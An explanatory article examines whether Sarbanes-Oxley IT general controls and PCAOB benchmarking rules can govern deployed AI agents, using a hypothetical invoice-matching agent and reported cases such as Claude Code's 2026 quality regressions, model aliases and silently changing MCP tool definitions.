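# Can Change Management and Access Controls Govern Model Updates in Deployed Agent Systems?

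## What are IT general controls, and what is an agent system?

IT general controls (ITGC) are a company's controls over who can access and change its computer systems, and over how it develops and runs them. A typical control requires a second person to approve any change to the accounting system before it is made. These controls matter to accountants because companies use software to produce their financial statements. The figure for money owed to suppliers, for example, is the sum of thousands of entries that nobody has added up by hand, so anyone who relies on the figure also relies on the program.

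An agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of AI that produces text, chooses and carries out steps by calling software tools. Given an invoice, an agent can look up the purchase order, compare the two and post the entry to the accounts. Its behaviour depends on program code, as with any software, but also on written instructions, documents it looks up while working, and a model that usually belongs to another company. General controls were developed for older kinds of software, so how far they cover agents is a practical question for any listed company that uses one in its accounting.

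### What Section 404 requires

In the United States, the legal duty comes from Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, codified in the U.S. Code as *Management assessment of internal controls*. It covers internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the processes that give reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements are reliable. Each annual report must state that management is responsible for these controls and give management's assessment of whether they were effective at the end of the fiscal year. The company's outside auditor must then attest to that assessment and report on it.

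The statute exempts smaller companies and a class of newer ones, "emerging growth companies", from the auditor's part. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed limiting the requirement to companies that have a public float (the value of the shares in public hands) of at least $2 billion and have been reporting for at least five years. According to the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), about 19 percent of public companies would still need the attestation, though these account for 93.5 percent of all public float. Management's part has no exemption for size, so a smaller listed company that runs an agent must still assess its controls.

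Management measures its controls against a published framework, typically the one from COSO, a committee of accounting and finance associations that added guidance on AI in 2026. The auditor must use the same framework. Under *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for this audit, even one material weakness makes a company's internal control ineffective. A material weakness is a flaw in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that an error large enough to matter to investors will reach the financial statements. It can exist even in a year when the statements contain no material error, so the auditor can't conclude from clean results that the controls are good. If nobody has found a wrong invoice from a company's agent, that record can influence how much testing the auditor does, but the auditor still has to test the control itself.

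Both assessments soon have to deal with software. In its guidance to management, the SEC (2007) distinguished controls that a program performs by itself, such as automated matching, from controls that depend on some function of a program, such as a calculation. It also described a mixed kind, in which a person investigates the items on a computer-generated exception report. Even a careful person may miss a bad invoice if the program leaves it off the report.

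### Application controls and the four families of general controls

An application control is a check built into a program to test individual transactions, such as one that blocks payment of an invoice with no matching purchase order. The Government Accountability Office's *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire*, issued in June 2026, is part of a federal audit manual that lists three aims for these checks. Completeness means that the records include every transaction that belongs in them. Accuracy means that the data are correct and timely. Validity means that the recorded transactions really happened, concern the organisation and followed the prescribed procedure.

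General controls keep the application controls working. *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), a handbook for management from the accounting firm KPMG, says that no one should expect them to prevent or detect a material misstatement directly. Suppose an auditor tests the invoice-matching check in March and finds that it works. The auditor has reason to believe the same check is still running in November because the company restricts who can alter the program and reviews each alteration. An audit rule even lets the auditor rely on last year's test, under certain conditions, when an automated control has not changed. If the general controls fail, the matching check may still work, but the March test is no longer reliable evidence that it does.

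KPMG and the SEC divide general controls into nearly the same four families:

- Program development covers building or buying a new system and moving data into it. A typical failure is a new system that starts life with incomplete or obsolete data from the old one.
- Program change covers alterations to a system already in use, both to its code and to its settings. Here the risk is a change that nobody approved, or one that does not work as intended.
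- Access covers who can log in and what they can do once inside. Typical failures are rights that exceed a person's job, and accounts that stay open after their owners have left.
- Computer operations covers the daily running of systems, including scheduled jobs and backups. An overnight job that processes only part of the data belongs here.

Not every family of controls matters every year; KPMG notes that program development can be left out in a year when the company neither built nor bought a system. The families also depend on one another, and program change depends most on access. In KPMG's example, someone with the root account on a UNIX operating system can edit the master list of suppliers directly, bypassing the accounting application's security. Even an excellent procedure for approving changes does little good if several people can bypass it.

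### One change, from request to release

Change management is the procedure a company uses to request, test, approve and release a change, and to reverse it if necessary. As an example, this section uses a hypothetical US-listed company whose financial year ends on 31 December. Its accounting system posts a matched supplier invoice without a manager's approval if the amount is under $2,500. The head of accounts payable, the team that pays suppliers, wants to raise that limit to $5,000.

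The head of accounts payable opens a ticket that gives the old value, the new value and the reason. The finance director, who is responsible for the system on the business side, approves the start of work, and the ticket records the name and date. A systems analyst then enters the new limit in a test copy of the accounting system, and a clerk runs three invoices through it. The system should post a matched invoice for $4,999, send one for $5,000 to a manager, and still refuse one for $3,000 that has no purchase order. The clerk attaches the expected and actual results to the ticket and signs off.

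The ticketing system now asks the finance director and the system's owner in the IT department to approve the release. Once both have approved, a member of the production support team who had no part in preparing the change enters the new limit in the live system. The live system's log records who changed the field, when, and the old and new values, which is the information needed to restore the old limit. This arrangement closely follows KPMG's sample controls. In some companies, a deployment program releases the change automatically once it has a record of every approval.

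Keeping the analyst out of the release and the approval is segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person or system can both make a change and approve it. GAO's reason is that the work of one person or group then serves as a check on the work of another. Its manual's standard for the whole procedure is that changes be "authorized, documented, tested, and independently reviewed".

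To check whether the company follows this procedure, an auditor can sample changes from the live system's log and ask for the ticket behind each one. Sampling tickets instead would miss any change made without one. KPMG advises management to test general controls over the whole period, not just at year-end. If someone raises the limit without approval in June and restores it in November, the setting will be correct on 31 December even though five months of invoices went through under the wrong limit.

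All of this is relatively easy because the controls cover only one number in one field. Three test invoices cover the cases that matter, and the system then applies the limit the same way to every invoice.

### The parts of an agent system

Suppose the same company now gives the matching work to an agent. The agent matches 10,000 supplier invoices a month, posts those under $5,000 without human review, and refers the rest to a clerk. It uses a hosted model, which runs on the model vendor's computers and receives the company's requests over the internet.

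For each invoice, the company's software sends the model standing instructions and the invoice text. The model returns a request to use a tool, for instance to look up purchase order 4471. The software runs the lookup and sends back the result. The model may then return a request to search the supplier's contract for an agreed price, and eventually it returns a request either to post the invoice or to have a clerk take over. Each reply depends on all the preceding text, so a stray sentence in a contract can affect whether an invoice gets paid.

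| Part | What it is | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that produces each next step | A vendor's hosted model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that accompany every task | How to match an invoice, and when to refer it to a clerk |
| Harness | The software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and default settings | The program that sends each invoice to the model and runs the tool requests that come back |
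| Retrieval corpus | The documents an agent can look up and read while it works | Supplier contracts, price lists, the accounting policy |
| Tools | Functions that the agent can call | Look up an order, post an invoice, refer it to a clerk |
| Memory | Notes that carry over from one task to later ones | A note that one supplier always bills freight separately |
| Credentials | The accounts and keys that give the agent access to other systems | A login to the accounting system with the right to post |

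Such an agent almost certainly falls within the Section 404 work. KPMG's *Mastering IT Scoping for SOX Compliance* (2026) counts a system as in scope if the company uses it to initiate, record, process or report transactions that affect significant accounts, and this one posts supplier invoices. At 10,000 invoices a month, each just under $5,000, the agent could post at most about $50 million a month without review. The real amount would be lower, but a 1% error rate would still mean 100 wrong entries a month, or 1,200 a year.

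KPMG's handbook lists artificial intelligence among its examples of applications, next to ordinary accounting packages, so the company can start by treating the agent system as an application. Some rows of the table fit the four families fairly easily. The harness and the tools are program code, and credentials fall under access. The system prompt is harder to classify because it works somewhat like a setting but is written in prose.

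The company could build the $5,000 limit into the posting tool, which would then reject any invoice of $5,000 or more, whatever the model requested. That would be an application control in the ordinary sense. Or the company could instruct the agent in the system prompt to refer such invoices to a clerk. A capable model will normally follow the instruction, but nothing in the system enforces it. The ticket, the approvals and the release could be identical in both cases, despite this difference in enforcement.

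The model raises a different difficulty because its name may not identify a fixed version. A snapshot is a model version with a fixed identifier, meant to stay the same until the vendor retires it. An alias is a model name that the vendor can point to a different snapshot. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a dated snapshot of one of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* says that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. The shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. In its documentation for that generation of models, Anthropic said that it typically moved aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, and recommended specific versions for production use.

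However, whoever reviews the agent's settings has to look the model name up, because its form doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic dropped the date from its identifiers beginning with the 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks just like the older alias but is a fixed snapshot.

If the invoice agent's harness calls the model by an alias, the vendor can point that alias to a different model without any change to the company's settings. Nobody at the company opens a ticket, so the log the auditor samples has no entry for the switch.

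For each part in the table, we can ask whether the old controls can govern it and whether governing it also governs what the agent does. The second question hardly needed asking for the approval limit in the accounting system, since whoever controlled the field and the program controlled the result. With the agent, the two answers can differ. The company might record, test and approve every part in the table and still not know whether the agent will match the next invoice correctly. It might also have no control over the model but still be certain that no invoice of $5,000 or more will post without a clerk, because a few lines of code in the posting tool prevent it.

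## Why does an unchanged program count as a tested one, and does that hold for an agent?

Auditors can rely on an earlier test of an automated control that has not changed, a practice they call benchmarking. The PCAOB sets out the rule in paragraphs .B28 to .B33 of AS 2201. The auditor's first test of the control establishes a baseline for later comparison. In a later year, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating the test, on two conditions. The general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective and continue to be tested, and the auditor must verify that the control has not changed since the baseline.

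The rule covers only fully automated controls. A clerk who matched invoices correctly last October may be overworked this October, or may have left, so last year's test of the clerk's work is weak evidence about this year's. A program's performance doesn't vary for such reasons. The rule can save auditors considerable work, because one set of general controls may support dozens of automated checks that they no longer have to retest every year.

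The rule, in paragraphs .B28 to .B33 of AS 2201, will stay the same for the invoice company's next financial year, which begins on 1 January 2027. A package of amendments takes effect on 15 December 2026, but in AS 2201 it changes only paragraph .09, on planning the audit, and adds a paragraph .99. The PCAOB (2025) had postponed the package by a year, and the board left the new date unchanged in September 2026. *Auditing Standards*, the PCAOB's list of current standards, excludes the package.

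### Four premises

Suppose that the company, before it had an agent, matched invoices with a fixed rule in its accounting software. The rule posts an invoice if it cites an open purchase order, if its price is no more than 2% above the price on that order, and if its total is under $5,000. Everything else goes to a clerk. The auditor tests the rule in October 2026 and wants to rely on the result in the audit of 2027. The PCAOB doesn't spell out the reasoning step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

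1. The program treats the same invoice the same way every time.
2. Identifiable files and settings fix how the program behaves.
3. The company can verify that those files and settings are the same as when the auditor tested the program.
4. The general controls prevent anyone from changing them without leaving a record.

Because of premise 1, the auditor needs to test only four invoices: one that meets all three conditions and three that each break a different one. Running the good invoice fifty times would give the same result each time. Premises 2 and 3 let the auditor still rely on the test results in 2027. Premise 4 covers the months in between, since comparing one October's settings with the next October's would miss a change that someone had already reversed.

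All four premises can hold for the fixed rule. As evidence for premise 3, the PCAOB mentions a report of the compilation dates of the programs in live use. Compiling turns source code into the program the computer runs, so an old date is evidence that nobody has replaced the program since. The auditor also considers whether the control corresponds to a defined program, and whether the application is stable, with few changes from one period to the next. The amount of evidence the auditor needs depends partly on the strength of the company's change controls.

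The data a program reads also matters. In paragraph .B30, the PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest income using a table of rates. The company's 2% tolerance is probably stored in a table too. If someone changed it to 20%, an invoice for $4,800 against a $4,000 order would post, and the program would still have its old compilation date. The auditor therefore has to check the table as well as the program, which is easy enough when the table holds one number.

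### Different answers to the same invoice

Now the company replaces the fixed rule with the agent. Premise 1 no longer holds, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. This happens partly because the software that runs it usually picks at random among likely next words. Suppose some suppliers add a freight charge that the purchase order doesn't mention, and the agent should refer their invoices to a clerk. If it does so 95% of the time, it will probably pass a test with one such invoice. But if 200 of these invoices arrive each month, it will post about ten of them wrongly, though nobody has changed anything. The auditor would need many test cases to discover the 5% error rate.

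This removes the reason for testing each kind of invoice only once, but benchmarking an agent could in principle still work, with a measured error rate as the baseline instead of a pass. An unchanged agent that receives a similar mix of invoices should make errors at a similar rate next year, so an auditor who measured the rate properly in 2026 would have some evidence about 2027. The PCAOB also allows a control to count as effective even if it sometimes deviates.

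It is less clear whether the wording of the rule allows this. The agent posts small invoices with no person involved, so it looks "entirely automated". But the PCAOB allows benchmarking because such controls are generally free of breakdowns due to human failure, and an agent that misreads a contract fails much as a clerk would. Elsewhere in AS 2201, an automated control is generally considered lower risk if the general controls are effective, but the risk also depends on the control's complexity and the judgement it requires. Unlike the fixed rule, which needs no judgement, the agent is automated and needs a good deal of it. That combination was rare in accounting software when the PCAOB adopted the standard in 2007.

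At least one standard-setter has noticed the problem. In August the IAASB (2026), which writes the International Standards on Auditing, proposed revisions to its standard on how auditors respond to risk. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, reproduces the consultation questions, one of which asks whether respondents support new guidance on how emerging technologies may affect how consistently automated controls operate. Under the draft guidance, auditors would consider consistency instead of assuming that every automated control has it by definition.

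### Finding everything that has to stay the same

Premise 2 requires a list of everything that determines the control's behaviour. The PCAOB refers in paragraph .B30 to "related files, tables, data, and parameters", which is broad enough to include an agent's system prompt, memory and retrieval corpus. A supplier's contract in the corpus can affect how the agent matches, just as the table of rates affects the interest calculation.

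Treating a contract as only an input seems right if all the agent does is compare the contract price with the price on the invoice. Purchase orders also change every day under the fixed rule, and no auditor would conclude from a new one that the rule had changed. The argument is less convincing for the rest of the contract. The fixed rule reads one number from the order and uses it in one known way, but an agent reads prose, and a clause such as "prices exclude seasonal surcharges" may lead it to accept charges that it would otherwise have referred to a clerk. An auditor can work out from a table of rates what a new rate will do, but would have to run the agent to find out what the clause will do.

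The corpus also changes routinely. If the company signs or amends 30 supplier contracts a month, the corpus will have had about 360 changes by the following October. The company's change controls may have worked properly and recorded every one, but the auditor still can't verify that the control "has not changed", and would have to judge which changes matter. The agent's memory is harder still to assess, because the agent adds notes to it as it works.

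Other parts of the agent system are still as easy to benchmark as the fixed rule. If the company builds the $5,000 limit into the posting tool, all four premises can hold for the limit, and the auditor could rely on an old test of it even in a year when the prompt, the corpus and the model all changed. If the limit were written in the system prompt instead, the auditor would need to test it again.

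### Software that the customer cannot modify

A hosted model also consists of files, mainly a very large set of numbers fixed by training, so premise 2 is true of it. Premise 3 is the difficulty, because the files are on the vendor's computers. The company sees the model's name and its replies, but cannot produce its own equivalent of a report of compilation dates. The nearest thing is a snapshot identifier, which is in effect the vendor's statement that the model has not changed. That can be good evidence, depending on how reliable the vendor is, but an alias is no evidence that the model is the same.

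According to the PCAOB (paragraph .B32), benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software when the possibility of program changes is remote, for example when the vendor doesn't allow access to the source code or modification of it. A hosted model appears to fit this example because the invoice company can't modify its vendor's model, but that alone doesn't make changes to the model a remote possibility.

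But the example depends on a fact about older software that the paragraph doesn't state. When a company buys a package and installs it on its own computers, it can't alter the program because it lacks the source code, and the vendor can't alter that copy unless the company installs an update. The chance of a change is therefore remote. The customer can't alter a hosted model either, but the vendor can, without the customer installing anything.

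| Software | Can the company alter it? | Can the vendor alter it without the company's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased package on the company's own computers | No, it lacks the source code | No, the company has to install the update |
| Hosted model | No | Yes |
| Model whose files anyone can download, run on the company's own computers | Yes, subject to its own change controls | No |

So .B32 fails because the vendor hosts the model, and the same problem arises with an accounting package that its vendor runs and updates online. If the company downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers, it could compare the files each year to show that they hadn't changed. Premises 3 and 4 would then be as reliable as the company's own general controls, although the agent might still give different answers to the same invoice.

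A vendor could make changes to a hosted model rare by promising to keep a snapshot fixed and to give notice before retiring it. The possibility of change might then be remote. But the auditor would be relying on the vendor's promise and change controls to support Premise 4, rather than on the company's general controls.

Paragraphs .B17 to .B27 of AS 2201 cover services that form part of a company's information system. A model that chooses which invoices to post is plausibly such a service. The PCAOB lists three sources of evidence for these services. The auditor can obtain a service auditor's report, in which an independent auditor reports on the supplier's controls, provided that it includes tests of whether those controls worked. The auditor can also test controls at the supplier directly, or test the company's own controls over the service, such as having staff independently redo a selection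 of the items the supplier processed. Only the last option needs no cooperation from the supplier.

A supplier's report usually covers a period that ends before the customer's year-end. If the gap is significant, the auditor must ask management whether it knows of any changes at the supplier since then, such as announced changes or newly discovered errors. This works reasonably well with a payroll processor that announces its changes, but badly after a silent update, in which the vendor alters the model's behaviour without notifying the customer beforehand. Management can truthfully answer that it knows of no change even though the model may be different.

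### Invoices of a kind that nobody tested

Even if all four premises are true, an old test can mislead. In paragraph .B33, the PCAOB describes a control designed on the assumption that a file will contain only positive amounts. The control stops being effective once the company begins to post credits (negative amounts) to the account, even though the program has not changed.

The fixed matching rule might well have this fault. Suppose a supplier issues a credit note for $40,000 and the accounting system records it as −$40,000. The rule posts anything under $5,000, which includes −$40,000. If the credit note cites an open purchase order, it will probably go into the accounts without anyone looking at it. The auditor's four test invoices were all for positive amounts, so none could have revealed the problem.

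An auditor can at least find such gaps in a fixed rule by reading it. The rule uses a purchase order number, a price and a total, so the auditor can ask what happens if any of them is missing, negative or in another currency. The agent has no comparable list of conditions. It reads the whole invoice, and invoices can differ in practically endless ways. One may be in Portuguese, cover two purchase orders or offer a discount for early payment. The agent may deal with many of these sensibly. It might well recognise the credit note and send it to a clerk, where the fixed rule would post it. But the auditor can't infer that from a test that contained no credit notes, or from the prompt.

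Because of faults like this, a baseline doesn't last forever. Under .B33, the auditor should establish a new one after a period of time. To decide when, the auditor considers changes in the business, the strength of the general controls, the nature of any changes to the program, the nature and timing of other related tests, and the consequences of an error.

### Would more frequent testing be enough?

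None of this shows that the PCAOB's rule is wrong, because the rule permits benchmarking but doesn't require it. An auditor who checked the conditions for the invoice agent would find that several fail, and would test the agent directly. A defender of the standard could add that it sets no minimum or maximum interval between tests, so an agent may need testing much more often than older software.

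This seems to be a correct reading of AS 2201, but current practice would have to change. Protiviti (2022), a consulting firm, reported that three years is generally considered an appropriate interval before a new baseline, though high-risk areas such as revenue are typically unsuitable for benchmarking at all. Three years is much too long for a model that its vendor can replace on any day. Some audit firms already test their own AI more often. In feedback from its technology roundtables, the IAASB (2026) listed iterative testing, dynamic monitoring and escalation procedures for anomalous behaviour among firms' emerging practices, and added that adoption varies significantly. The firms' AI tools help with audits and are not clients' controls, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that repeated testing is practical.

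More frequent testing is most useful against changes that the company can't see. If the agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and the vendor changes the model the day after a monthly test, nearly 10,000 invoices will go through before the next test. With daily testing, the number falls to about 330. The test still has to be good enough to detect the change, and a short test could easily miss a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%.

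Testing more often helps less when the agent's answers vary even though nothing has changed. The company then needs many cases at once, because combining a month of small daily tests makes sense only if the agent stayed the same all month, which is in doubt. Running the same fifty test invoices every morning also won't show how the agent handles a new kind of invoice. The company would have to keep adding cases, perhaps from invoices that suppliers have recently sent.

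Choosing the interval between tests is also harder for an agent than for a fixed rule. Under .B33, the auditor considers the nature of any changes to the program. A company's change records show these for a fixed rule, but the company and its auditor may not know how often a hosted model changes. The company might do better to base the interval on how many wrongly posted invoices it could tolerate before a test caught the problem.

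Year-end adds another constraint, because the auditor's opinion on internal control is about the position on 31 December. Under AS 2201, if a company replaces a control during the year, the auditor can rely on the new one for that opinion as long as it has been in effect long enough to test. Suppose a new model counts as a new control, and the vendor switches models on 15 December. The auditor would then have 17 days of operation to examine, or roughly 5,500 invoices. That may be enough for a control that runs hundreds of times a day, provided somebody noticed the switch.

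The audit of the financial statements needs more evidence. To rely on the agent for all of 2027, the auditor needs evidence that it worked throughout the year, which requires evidence about each model that ran. The auditor could instead check more invoices directly and not rely on the agent. That might be enough to support the figure for money owed to suppliers, but it would not support the opinion on internal control, for which the auditor still has to test the control itself.

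## What can change an agent's behaviour, and who makes the change?

An auditor who wants to rely on last October's test of the invoice agent needs to know what could have changed since then. The table lists eight ways the agent's behaviour could have changed, assuming the company bought its harness from a supplier and gets some of the tools from its accounting software vendor.

| Route | Who makes the change | Is there an item to approve? | Is the company told? |
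|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model vendor | Only the model name in the settings | Usually when a new snapshot comes out, but an alias can move by itself |
| Serving software | The model vendor | No | Usually not |
| Harness defaults | The harness supplier | Yes, if the company decides when to install a new version | Partly, through release notes |
| System prompt | The company, and the harness supplier for any built-in part | Yes for the company's own text | Not reliably about the built-in part |
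| Tool definitions | Whoever runs the tool | Only if the company keeps a copy of what it approved | Often not |
| Retrieval corpus | Purchasing, legal and finance staff | Yes, each document, though staff may have approved it for another purpose | Yes, but perhaps not the people who run the agent |
| Stored memory | The agent | Only if the harness holds new notes for review | Only if someone reads the notes |
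| User input | Suppliers, through their invoices, and clerks | No | The company receives every invoice, but few people read them |

Most of these routes, like a moved alias, can change the agent's behaviour without anyone at the company opening a ticket. A fault in the serving software, the vendor's program for running the model, can make the answers worse even when the weights (the numbers that make up the model) stay the same. This happened at Anthropic in 2025.

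### Three changes to Claude Code

A supplier can also change an agent considerably without touching the model or the serving software. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, comes with its own harness. In March and April 2026, users complained for about six weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in the product. The models had not changed, and neither had the API, the interface that customers' own programs use to call them.

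On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog in the product and announced it for two subscription plans in the release note, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*. Users soon reported that the agent felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

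The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The harness was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning from the conversation once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, automated verification, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

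On 16 April, Anthropic introduced a new model, Opus 4.7, and added a line to the system prompt to make the agent less wordy. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the added line on 20 April.

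Customers could learn about the change to reasoning effort from the release notes, but not about the change to the system prompt. The 16 April entries in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) include details as minor as display tearing in certain terminal windows, but omit the prompt's length limit. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) asked the company to at least tell users when the system prompt changes.

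The complaints were hard to reproduce. Each change affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Many of its staff used a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the problems harder to reproduce, and one of them hid the caching bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build.

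The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. Anthropic called this a corner case, but some customers used such sessions often. Willison (2026), a software developer with 11 of them open at the time, estimated spending more time in them than in recently started ones.

Anthropic eventually found the faults through specific examples that users sent in. Fortune (2026) reported that users also complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working alongside the agent notices a drop in quality and can correct it, whereas an automated pipeline may carry on for several tasks before anyone sees a problem. The invoice agent is such a pipeline, since nobody looks at the invoices it posts.

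The invoice company would have avoided all three changes if it had written its own harness and called the model through the API. If it had built its agent with the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, it could have been affected, because the SDK was among the products Anthropic listed.

A company that depends on someone else's harness can treat each new version as a change and decide when to install it. Since June 2026, organisations that manage Claude Code centrally can require an approved range of versions, according to Anthropic (2026). This gives the company something to approve. It also lets the company delay installation, and waiting a week would have avoided the length limit entirely. But the approval itself would probably not have stopped the release. The approver would have seen release notes that omitted the prompt line, and Anthropic's own testers, who knew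 the exact line, had found nothing wrong with it.

Anthropic has since committed to running a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also said it would have more staff use the public build, and would wait before releasing any change that might reduce quality, then release it gradually. An auditor would recognise these as change controls, but the vendor runs them, so the invoice company would need some evidence that they work.

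### New harness, same model

Anthropic's account covers one product over a few weeks. Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of the harness more systematically by holding the model fixed. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness on 169 programming tasks, with the model able to see only a small amount of text at a time. The model completely solved 43 tasks with one configuration and 72 with the other. When it could see much more text, the two configurations performed about equally on two of the three benchmarks, so the effect of a harness change can depend heavily on the conditions.

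*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of another coding harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 tasks with the same model. The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant improvement over time, while the amount of text the model processed per task rose by more than 70%. One release, a day after its predecessor, increased that amount by 52% without solving any more tasks. Every change the researchers linked to a loss of quality had passed the project's automated checks, which covered whether the code ran correctly but not how well the agent worked. With only 50 tasks, the study could easily have missed small changes in accuracy.

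Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that users regularly blame the model for such changes. If the invoice company's error rate rose after a harness update, the company might make the same mistake and spend weeks asking the model vendor about a model that hadn't changed.

Both studies concern coding agents, whose harnesses change unusually fast. The five projects that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed each averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. A harness for matching invoices is probably simpler and changes less often, but its supplier may also have fewer users to report faults.

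A change to a default setting can remove a human check. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on three of its plans. In this mode, background safety checks replace the prompts that ask a person for permission. Anthropic announced the change beforehand, and it may be sensible for programmers, who otherwise approve many trivial steps. In an accounting system, a similar change could remove an approval that the company had listed as a control, even though no one at the company had changed the setting. A new default can also change which model is used. The 4 March release of Claude Code moved users who had pinned Opus 4 or 4.1 to Opus 4.6, according to the NewReleases copy of the release note.

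The company can partly protect itself by specifying a value for every setting that matters, even when that value matches the default. A new default then has no effect on the agent, as long as the supplier doesn't remove the setting.

### How developers record prompt changes

Developers often keep poor records of prompts, although a company's own system prompt ought to be the easiest part of an agent to control. The company writes it and can keep every version, and any accountant can read it. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Developers normally add a short message explaining each change they save there. Of 931 such messages, only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt change, and 142 of those were about as vague as "Update prompts". Only 62, or roughly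 7% of the total, described the change specifically.

Tests were even rarer. The researchers found usable test cases or sample inputs in only seven of 101 projects with documented prompt changes. When they ran these, the model's answers changed as the developer had intended in four projects, stayed the same in two, and changed in a way nobody had asked for in one. Seven projects are too few to establish a rate, but even a complete record of what the developer wrote would not have shown which outcome had occurred.

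Some of the edits also left a prompt contradicting itself. One developer reduced the amount of code to generate at a time from 400 lines to 150, but left a later sentence asking for the next 400. The invoice company could easily make the same mistake. To raise the approval limit in its accounting system, it changed one number in one field, but the system prompt may mention the limit in two places. If someone updates only one, the agent has two limits and may follow different ones on different invoices.

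The projects in this study were open-source Python programs, and the data end in August 2024. A listed company's change procedure would require better records if it covers prompts. A developer who sees rewording a prompt as tidying up may not open a ticket for it.

More recent research has studied the files that give coding agents standing instructions, which act much like a system prompt. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers had modified 67% of the instruction files for Claude Code more than once. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 155 files in another format and found that they changed less often. Half had never changed, 23% had changed once, and 6% had at least ten recorded changes. A company probably can't predict how often its own prompt will change, so it makes more sense to require approval for each change than to review the prompt at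 fixed dates.

One person usually looks after these files. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that the main author's average share of ownership ranged from 88% to 96% across four formats. This suggests that a second person reviewing a change often knows the file much less well than the main author, and may approve the change without seeing its consequences. It isn't evidence that segregation of duties was missing, because someone else may have reviewed the edits.

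Prompts can also grow because people are afraid to delete rules. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites work by Chakrabarti in which instruction files tended to accumulate rules over time and recording the reason for a rule made it easier to remove later. Suppose the invoice agent's prompt tells it to refer every invoice in Portuguese to a clerk because the agent used to misread Portuguese dates. The rule will probably stay forever unless the ticket records that reason, so that someone can test whether a newer model still misreads the dates.

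### Why approval should attach to a tool's content

A tool definition gives the model the tool's name, a prose description and the inputs the tool accepts. The model relies on the description to decide when to use the tool, so a new description can affect the agent much as a new line in the system prompt can. Suppose the accounting vendor describes its posting tool as "Posts an invoice to the ledger" and later, to be helpful, adds "Use for any invoice with a purchase order number". The agent may now post some invoices that it would have referred to a clerk because of a price difference. The tool's name is the same, and its code may be too.

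Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs, called servers. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the public MCP registry, where developers list their servers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change had left every identifier the same, and 370 servers had moved to a different host under their old name. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so these figures leave out changes to the text that the model reads.

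Most of these changes are surely routine, as Kraishan says of the moves to a new host, and the typical server in the registry is little known. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and latest versions of 515 servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

To test whether this affects agents, the same researchers had a language model alter the tools of 123 servers in ways that imitated real updates. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded, then did 13.7% and 14.4% worse on the tasks. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the drop, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. Because the updates were artificial, these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of real ones, but even a well-meant improvement to a tool can evidently make an agent perform worse.

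Approving a tool by name does not protect the company from any of this. According to *ETDI* (2025), client programs typically don't recheck a tool's full definition on each use after it is approved, and the approval often rests on the name. The company would be safer storing the exact text of the definition it approved, so that the harness can compare it with the current one before each run and stop using the tool if they differ.

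OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a similar arrangement for business customers. When an administrator approves a server, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" copy of the server's tools and their inputs. If the developer later changes a tool, the administrator can compare the old and new versions, and the change takes effect only after the administrator publishes it. However, ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators that a tool needs review, and calls to a tool that no longer matches the frozen copy may fail. Such a failure would be tolerable for the invoice agent, as long as the harness then sends the invoice to a clerk.

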